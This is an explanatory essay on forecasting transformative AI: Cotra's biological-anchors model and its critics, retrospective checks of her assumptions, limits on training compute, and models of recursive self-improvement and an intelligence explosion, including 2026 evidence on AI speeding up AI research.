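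H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to write grammatical English gets useful feedback after every word, and she expected models with short horizons to handle much customer service, clerical work and routine programming. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years. The total computation is proportional to H, so a horizon of a year requires about 30 million times as much as a horizon of a second.

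Cotra didn't choose one biological comparison. She used six "anchors" and gave each a weight, shown here with the medians from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
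| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six were much too low. With these weights, the median of the whole distribution is roughly 10^35 FLOP.

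She then needed to know when anyone could pay for it, and made three assumptions:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, and levels off after falling a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

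Together these make training about 2.5 times as effective each year. At that pace, closing the gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10^35 FLOP would take 29 years, until 2049. Cotra's full model included faster growth before 2025 and limits on growth later, but its result was similar. It gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052 that she rounded to 2050.

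In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from about 15% to 35%. She did so because AI had improved faster than she expected, she had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, and she had become more optimistic that training with short horizons would be enough.

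The Chinchilla result, published a few months earlier, pushed her estimate slightly the other way. Relying largely on Kaplan and colleagues, she had assumed that the number of examples grows as P^0.8, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to P. If both rules agree for a model of GPT-3's size, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 4.4 times as much data as she had assumed. That would make the data much harder to collect, but the increase is tiny compared with the uncertainty about the horizon.

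### One lifetime, or all of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, a brain's first 32 years (about 10^9 seconds) come to

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, or twenty times the estimated computation of a human brain over a lifetime. GPT-4 could do some things that few adults can, but it couldn't do all the desk work that an ordinary adult can.

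Cotra had expected an anchor this low to fail. Epoch AI gives her figure as about 10^27 before the last adjustments, and her median as 10^28, ten thousand times the simple product, presumably because she allowed for machines learning much less efficiently than brains. She pointed out that engineers' products are often less efficient than nature's. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had a good chance of using enough computation for transformative AI. This second reason is sensible, but it weakens the anchor. If a forecaster raises the requirement whenever machines reach it without becoming transformative, the estimate depends mostly on the machines' results and very little on the brain.

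So a lifetime's worth of computation isn't enough with just any method and any data. A better method might still succeed with 10^24 FLOP, since children seem to. The brain estimate might also be too low. Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime's computation between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4's training used less than the top of that range. Evolution has also given a baby's brain a structure and a way of learning, so it doesn't start as a random network, and the lifetime anchor doesn't account for this.

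Brains may also use far more computation per token than language models do. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* estimated that people learn from the equivalent of a few billion tokens. If so, a brain performs around 3 × 10^14 operations for every token it learns from, compared with about 10^12 for GPT-3. But people learn from much more than words. One commenter estimated that the senses take in about 10^15 bits over 30 years, while GPT-3's training text contained at most about 6 × 10^12 bits. Whether people need less data than machines therefore depends on whether sensory input is counted.

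The evolution anchor charges for everything that the lifetime anchor gets for free. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that on average each did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. Over something like a billion years, a total of 10^41 FLOP works out at a few thousand operations per second for each animal. (The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives this anchor as 10^45. Either figure is hopelessly far beyond any budget.)

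Engineers should need much less computation than evolution did to produce intelligence because, unlike evolution, they can aim for it and try to work out which changes would help. According to a comment on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, Cotra did not divide the total for evolution by some factor to reflect this, but treated it as a soft upper limit. The limit is soft partly because the total covers only nervous systems, and repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating an environment.

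### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that none of these forecasts helps to predict when AGI will arrive. He made his case through imagined conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

Yudkowsky compared the anchors to a forecast based on energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. We can see that the energy forecast is absurd only because we know how both use energy, but we don't know in detail how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

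In his view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first, but they can know that knowledge is rarely lost, so estimates of the required computing power based on present methods will tend to be too high. He therefore rejected the idea that Cotra's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. If the methods of 2020 would not succeed until 2050, researchers would spend those thirty years looking for methods that need less computing power.

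Cotra accounted for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed would halve at regular intervals. Yudkowsky applied this assumption to past systems. It seemed to imply that researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with methods from before the transformer and only about twice the computing power, and that they could have played professional-level Go with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. He found both very hard to believe. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which suggests that he was right to doubt a constant rate.

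He also made fun of the date. According to an old joke, human-level AI is always thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave a date of 2050. The joke is a weak argument against the forecast, since Cotra's result depends on growth rates that can be checked, and different rates give a different date.

Some of Cotra's defenders accepted much of this and made weaker claims for the anchors. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for bounding timelines. Used this way, the report is an argument against people who are sure that transformative AI is centuries away, since even expensive ways of building it look affordable much sooner, and a cheaper way would bring it earlier still. But such a bound is too loose to show whether to expect it in 2030 or 2050.

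Carl Shulman defended the focus on computation in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He pointed out that the computing power used in AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress, especially since researchers invent many algorithms to take advantage of new machines. It made sense to him to take the most care in modelling the input that changes most.

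Vanessa Kosoy replied that algorithms can keep improving even when the amount of research labour is steady, because researchers build on what they already know. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let Eliza, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm uses computation well only up to a certain scale, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. Kosoy thought this might justify treating the brain as an upper limit, but she still saw no reason to think that a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods would perform like a brain. Cotra gave that assumption 65% of the weight in her forecast.

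Paul Christiano had some evidence from chess that could support both Shulman and Kosoy. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about 50 times less computing power than the actual winner, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of well over 1,000. By that measure, hardware mattered more. For playing at the 2015 level, however, algorithms look far more important, because the old programs can't reach that level with any realistic amount of computing power.

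### Which assumption failed

By 2026 it was possible to check some of Cotra's numbers. Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison that John Crox made in 2025 from Epoch AI's data, found her fairly accurate on spending and prices. Her big error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figures showed them making it three times as efficient each year. The compute used in the largest training runs was also growing 3.6-fold a year. Multiplied together, the two rates mean that effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year.

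(Astral Codex Ten says that Cotra expected an overall rate of 3.6, but her assumptions for the years after 2025 come to only 2.5, which makes the miss larger.)

At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, covering the 11.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10^35 FLOP takes about 11 years instead of 29, which moves the forecast from 2049 to 2031. Crox used the new rates in a successor to Cotra's model that also accounts for AI speeding up research, and got 2030. If algorithms at the largest scales improve only 2.2-fold a year, as the work by Gundlach and colleagues implies, the simple calculation gives 2033.

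Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the computing power needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened that halving time because she thought researchers would improve faster on narrow tests than on a broad, transformative task. But researchers made faster progress on the largest language models than on AlexNet's task, where they had probably found most of the easy improvements.

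This partly vindicates Yudkowsky. The estimate was wrong in the direction he predicted, and it misjudged how quickly growing knowledge reduces the computing power needed. But he also expected a change of method too fundamental to express as a rate of algorithmic progress, and Astral Codex Ten argues that no such change had occurred by 2026.

Nobody yet knows whether Cotra's anchors were right. Astral Codex Ten counts it in her favour that the corrected model agrees with what many people in the field now expect. This agreement is weak support, because those people have seen the same trends in computing power and algorithms and could all be wrong together. A real test would require a transformative model and a record of how much computation was used to train it.

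Faster growth does make the choice of anchor less important. The medians for the lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that growth would close in 33 years at Cotra's pace but in under 13 years at 10.7 times a year. As with Moravec's retina, an enormous error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast by a tolerable number of years, provided that the growth continues.

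### How far training runs can grow

Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is among the largest published figures. That is 25 times GPT-4's total, or growth of about fourfold a year. If growth continued at 3.6-fold a year, the largest runs would reach about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. This is only an extrapolation, since the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish their totals.

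Training has also become harder to summarise in one number. The scaling laws describe the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better text-predicting model than its predecessors, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI got a better return on its spending from reinforcement learning. An operation in one phase may improve a model more than an operation in the other, and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't provide a way to compare the two.

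Electricity supply limits the size of a training run. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits and draws up to 700 watts. A run of 10^28 FLOP that lasts 100 days and averages 40% of peak speed needs 2.9 million of these chips. The chips draw 2 gigawatts, and perhaps 4 with cooling and other equipment, which is the output of about four large nuclear reactors. A run a hundred times as large would need a hundred times the power if it used the same chips and took the same time, though newer chips do more computation per watt.

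Chips and money impose similar limits. At late-2025 prices, the chips for that run cost about $32 billion, a little over half of the $60 billion that buyers were spending on AI chips each quarter. The chips to perform 10^30 FLOP in 100 days would cost $3.2 trillion, or about 13 years of spending at that rate. A longer run would need fewer chips, but if it takes too long, a developer who starts a year later with cheaper chips and better algorithms may finish first.

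Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would still be possible by 2030, given the limits set by power, chip production, data and communication delays between chips. Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to start slowing towards the end of the decade. Once spending stops rising, training compute can grow only about as fast as price-performance. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, training compute would grow 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers need computing power for their experiments.

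Developers could run short of training data before they run short of chips. One commenter on Cotra's update compared an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of publicly available text with the 22 trillion examples her median model would need. The estimate of available text was too low, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. But the supply of good writing is still limited, and developers now also use text generated by other models, as well as images and recordings.

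### Computation at run time

Since 2024, developers have also improved results by having models do more computing after training. A model can write out its reasoning at length before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and choose the best attempt. At two operations per parameter for each token, Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much.

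Two systems with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, so a forecast that tracks only training compute will miss some of the progress. The Chinchilla rule also leaves out the cost of running a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some developers deliberately train a small model on far more than the rule's optimal 20 tokens per parameter. This wastes some training compute but makes the model cheaper to run.

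Run-time computation is also relevant to Moravec's question of how much computing power it takes to run a mind. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour. Llama 3.1 405B could write more than four million tokens with that many operations, so even very long chains of reasoning use little computation compared with the brain estimates.

Anyone with enough hardware to train a model can also run many copies of it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, and running it takes 2N per token, so the computation used to train Chinchilla would be enough for it to process 4.2 trillion tokens. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run about 120,000 copies at four tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read. The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training. Even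 so, the first developer to train a human-level model would probably have enough hardware to put many copies to work at once, unless each copy needed an enormous amount of computation for its reasoning.

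## Machines that speed up their own improvement

A developer with the hardware to run many copies of a human-level model could have some of them work on designing its successor. The last two premises of the hardware argument depend on what happens next. Progress would presumably speed up, but it might settle at a new steady pace, or slow again as the easy improvements ran out. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

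### Growth that feeds its own rate

Steady doubling never reaches infinity, but growth with a shrinking doubling time can. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh contrasts 2^t, which is always finite, with 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. He notes that many people who predict a singularity argue only for steady doubling.

To get the second kind, the growth rate has to rise with the level already reached. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and its growth rate is ky^ε, where k and ε are positive numbers. Then

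dy/dt = ky^(1+ε), which gives y = (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε),

and y becomes infinite at t = 1/(εk). Even weak feedback is enough. If y doubles every two years at the start, it reaches infinity in just under three years when ε = 1, and in about 29 years when ε = 0.1. In Kurzweil's double exponential the growth rate rises too, but with the calendar and not with the level, so it never produces an infinity.

### Solomonoff's equations

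Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, applied this kind of feedback to computing. Ray Solomonoff was a physicist by training who studied how machines could learn general rules from examples. He imagined a time when machines could solve problems about as well as people in a few fields, including computer science, and wrote two equations for what would follow:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

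- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on machines that do research. At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists provide.
- A is the rate at which a community of size 1 improves x.
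- t is the time in years.

In the first equation, spending increases the number of researchers, and each dollar adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper at a rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff assumed that people alone doubled computing's price-performance every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733.

The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Since Rx = dc/dt, this becomes dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt, and integrating from the start gives

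x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1).

Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates. The community's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the case ε = 1, and the community becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. Solving the equation exactly gives slightly earlier dates than Solomonoff published, perhaps because he approximated the solution numerically.

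| R | Years to infinity, Solomonoff | Years to infinity, exact solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

Cutting the spending by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff used R = 0.1 for his forecast. He guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so hardware equal to ten thousand brains, his figure for the whole computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity around 2036, if the software was ready.

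He didn't believe in the infinity. When one turns up in science, he wrote, it usually means that the equations stop being valid somewhere on the way to it. He thought the weakest assumption was that the cost of computation would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor. He foresaw enough of these to lower the cost by several more orders of magnitude, but beyond that he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". His more modest forecast was that the community would become at least a hundred times as large within the 11 years.

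Even in this modest version, nearly all the progress comes near the end. With R = 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, is ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times after 10.9. In that last year or so, the computing power a dollar buys has to grow another hundredfold. By the end it has to double about every two weeks, but chip factories take months to turn a blank wafer into working chips.

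Solomonoff's price forecast was fairly accurate. At the end of 2025, graphics chips with a combined peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain, cost about $11,000, against the $10,000 he had projected. Buyers were spending $240 billion a year, far more than $10 million, and adding over 20 million such "brains" annually. That makes R about 2,000, at which his model reaches infinity in six weeks. Nothing like that happened, because a chip as fast as a brain can't by itself do the work of a computer scientist. Solomonoff had allowed for this. He called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years.

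### Doublings in subjective time

A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without any calculus. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes it from a 1996 text by Yudkowsky and calls it the most compelling argument for expecting a singularity. Suppose researchers take two years of work to double the speed of computers, and machines take over the research. Two years later the machines run twice as fast, so they fit the next two years' work into one calendar year. After that the doublings take six months, three months, and so on:

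2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligent agents, remarks that Moore's law would then predict its own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. He accepts that physics probably rules out a true infinity, but he thinks a planet converted into the best possible computers would be a fair approximation, because present computers are so far from the physical limits.

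The sum is finite only if every part of the research speeds up along with the machines' thinking. Suppose 10% of the original two years is spent on work that doesn't speed up, such as building factories or waiting for a physical test. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.1, 0.65, 0.425 and so on, but never less than 0.2. Infinitely many of them no longer fit into a finite time, and growth approaches an ordinary exponential. Computers would still end up doubling in speed about every ten weeks, so much of the disruption would remain.

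### Faster thinking and better thinking

Both arguments are about speed, and Hutter doubts that more speed always means more intelligence. He imagines a society of minds running as software in a virtual world. If the minds and their surroundings all speed up equally, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the activity become too fast to follow and eventually can't tell it from noise. There has been a speed explosion, but neither group has observed an intelligence explosion.

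Speeding up only the minds helps them, since they can think longer about each thing they observe. But they learn less about the world per hour of thinking, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Using the extra computing power to add more minds could make the society more inventive without making any member cleverer. He sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

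Intelligence may also have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't improve, even with a faster computer. Chess has a perfect strategy too, though finding it takes far too much computation. Hutter and a colleague have proposed a general measure of intelligence that runs from 0 to 1, based on how well an agent achieves its goals across all computable environments. Some agent has the highest possible score on this measure. Hutter thinks people are probably a long way below that score but can't rule out that they are close.

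Whether intelligence explodes depends partly on the units used to measure it, so a ceiling doesn't settle the question. If a program's skill I rises at a steady rate until it reaches a limit of 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity in finite time, although I itself shows no sudden change. Conversely, Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if one measures its logarithm. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore requires a scale that matters for some other reason, such as the rate at which researchers make discoveries.

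### Harder ideas and more researchers

Under Solomonoff's second equation, a community of fixed size can keep doubling price-performance forever. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, in practice, industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to progress at a steady rate. They cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

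This does not rule out a runaway. Density doubled about 21 times over those four decades, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If price-performance gets harder to improve at the same rate, the right-hand side of Solomonoff's second equation gains a factor of x^(−0.2). With R = 0.1, the equations then reach infinity after about 14.6 years instead of 11. The infinity disappears only if the exponent falls to −1, where each doubling takes twice as many researchers as the last and growth is an ordinary exponential. A runaway therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast the machines multiply.

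Walsh gives an example in which the growing difficulty of improvement limits a machine's intelligence. If the first generation of improvement adds half the machine's original intelligence, and each later generation adds half as much as the one before, the machine can improve forever without quite doubling its intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but the halving is an assumption. Gains of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also diminish, but their total grows without limit.

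Walsh's evidence was mostly that learning programs level off at their tasks, and that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself. In 2016 he could say that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving the learning method itself, which people still had to work out. This point has dated, because in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on a language model, found changes that cut the time to train language models by 1%. The gain is small, but it is an improvement to the training process itself. Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, and doubted only that they would improve themselves at a runaway pace.

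He also argued that the difficulty of some problems limits what faster hardware can achieve. If solving a problem of size n takes 2^n steps, doubling a computer's power lets it handle a problem just one unit larger, so exponential growth in computing power gives only linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. He acknowledges that many useful problems have good approximate solutions that take far fewer steps to find.

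Economists have looked for signs of runaway growth in national statistics, and William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). In his analysis, the outcome depends crucially on how easily information technology can replace other things, both in what people buy and in how firms produce it. If information goods account for 5% of spending and grow by 20% a year while everything else grows by 1%, the whole economy grows by about 2%. It will keep growing at that rate if the 5% share never changes. Growth accelerates only if people substitute cheap information for other things so readily that the share keeps rising. On the production side, an economy heading for a singularity should show faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital instead of workers.

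Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity failed. Where a trend did point toward one, it was so slow that the economy would need around a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity. His data predate language models, but AI's effects on the wider economy are still hard to find. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These are good reasons to doubt that explosive growth has begun across the economy, but a loop of self-improvement confined to AI laboratories could run for some time before it changed national accounts.

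For the opposite case, Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson, who estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size would make it double in weeks or months. The past two jumps show that growth can speed up enormously, but two examples are very little to extrapolate from.

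### Can software improve itself on fixed hardware?

Solomonoff's loop depends on new hardware, which factories have to make. Since about 2023 the argument has shifted to a loop that could work without new hardware, in which better algorithms let the same chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. If that were enough, an intelligence explosion could take place inside existing data centres. Hutter thought an explosion on fixed hardware was implausible, even with better algorithms.

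The main objection is that AI research consists largely of experiments, which also need computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) framed this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computation. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for scarce computation, for instance through better-designed experiments, but if it is below 1, extra thinking can do so only temporarily. At zero, a million researchers with enough computing power for a thousand experiments get no more done than a thousand researchers would.

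To estimate the number, they looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as computation became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do, so they made a second estimate based on how many experiments near the size of those models a company could afford. This time they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would rule out an explosion in all but implausible circumstances.

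The estimates differ because one counts units of computation, which got much cheaper over the decade, and the other counts full-sized experiments, which got more expensive. The estimates rest on only 27 observations and require assuming that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

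Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If AI researchers became better than people at making such predictions, they could get more out of the same chips. The results from Gundlach and colleagues are discouraging on this point, because the most valuable improvements they studied showed little of their benefit at small scale. The results also suggest a second limit. If new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, even perfect research eventually stops helping when the amount of training compute is fixed. A possible reply, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms of that kind only because they expected more computation each year, and might find others if they didn't.

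In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, leaves out the need for experiments and asks whether AI could supply enough of the thinking. Earlier models measured research labour as a single quantity, which implies that some number of first-year students could outdo a brilliant researcher. Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computation produces on those tasks.

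An explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. With efficiency alone, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. At the values he uses, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, and on 90% of them about 370-fold. With capability alone, a fixed stock of chips must be spread over more and more tasks. For each kind of progress he calculates a return, which is the number of times efficiency or capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1, because each doubling of effort then yields more than enough progress to produce the next.

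He estimates the return at 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and at 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that draw at random from the uncertainty in each input, an explosion happens 49% of the time. A shortage of computation for experiments could stop some of those explosions, so this isn't quite a forecast of even odds. The simulations are most useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

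Hardware can improve too. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields that help one another, in an economy that invests part of its extra output in more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the result depends heavily on that condition. The simulation also starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

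### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model.

1. Algorithms become 1% more efficient.
2. Models trained with them score about 0.065 points higher on the index.
3. If each point makes research 15% more productive, research effort rises by about 1%.
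4. That extra effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, and the loop has reproduced the original gain.

The loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues had little evidence for the actual figure. In early 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that using the company's models sped up their work about fourfold. Those models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when such tools made no clear difference. This implies a gain of 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high.

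The comparison is fragile, though. The 15% threshold assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been tripling each year. They also cite an estimate that algorithms, counting every stage of training, have been improving tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and effort grew as assumed, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold goes back up if effort has been growing faster than they assumed, which is quite possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which the tools were improving. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

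Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that better evidence has to come from inside the companies, because public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. The companies' own measures have risen quickly but are hard to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February, and used its own models to make the ratings. Its engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. People still had to review the code, and this review became the new bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

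METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, 2026). Most of AI's contribution came from researchers using it as an assistant, and little from AI working alone.

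Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with models improving less than twice as fast. They may have been exaggerating. But if half of the work ran 12 times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, the whole would go only 1.85 times as fast. The part of the work that doesn't speed up would limit progress here, just as it undermines the sum of the subjective years.

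METR's result also has weaknesses of its own. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

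A doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and applies it to improvements. If the number is 0.5, a gain of 10% leads to further gains of 5%, 2.5% and so on, for a total of about 20% including the first gain. If it is above 1, each gain is bigger than the last. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, so its record can't show what would happen on fixed hardware. A growth rate that kept rising while the supply of chips and people stayed level would be stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

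Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be most useful for improving algorithms where a computer can quickly check the result. Some of those improvements are limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Gains could also concentrate in coding, mathematics and other checkable work, and be much smaller for skills that depend on slow or messy experience of the world. Vinge's last premise, that superhuman machines speed up progress in general, depends on those skills too, so a narrow loop would not support it unless the narrow systems discovered how to learn them.

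## Joining machines to living brains

Vinge thought the easiest way to a superhuman mind might be intelligence amplification, which starts with a human mind and adds tools, networks or direct links to machines. AI researchers have to work out what a mind is and then build all of it. He argued that adding to a living brain avoids most of that work because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He also thought amplification was well under way without its developers noticing, since every improvement in how people find and share information adds a little to natural intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test.

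This is a good argument about where to start, but it provides little evidence about how far one can get. An amplified person has to go well beyond the human level while keeping most of the original parts, and brains are hard to modify. In *The Technological Singularity*, notes for a later talk, Vinge (2010) conceded that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context.

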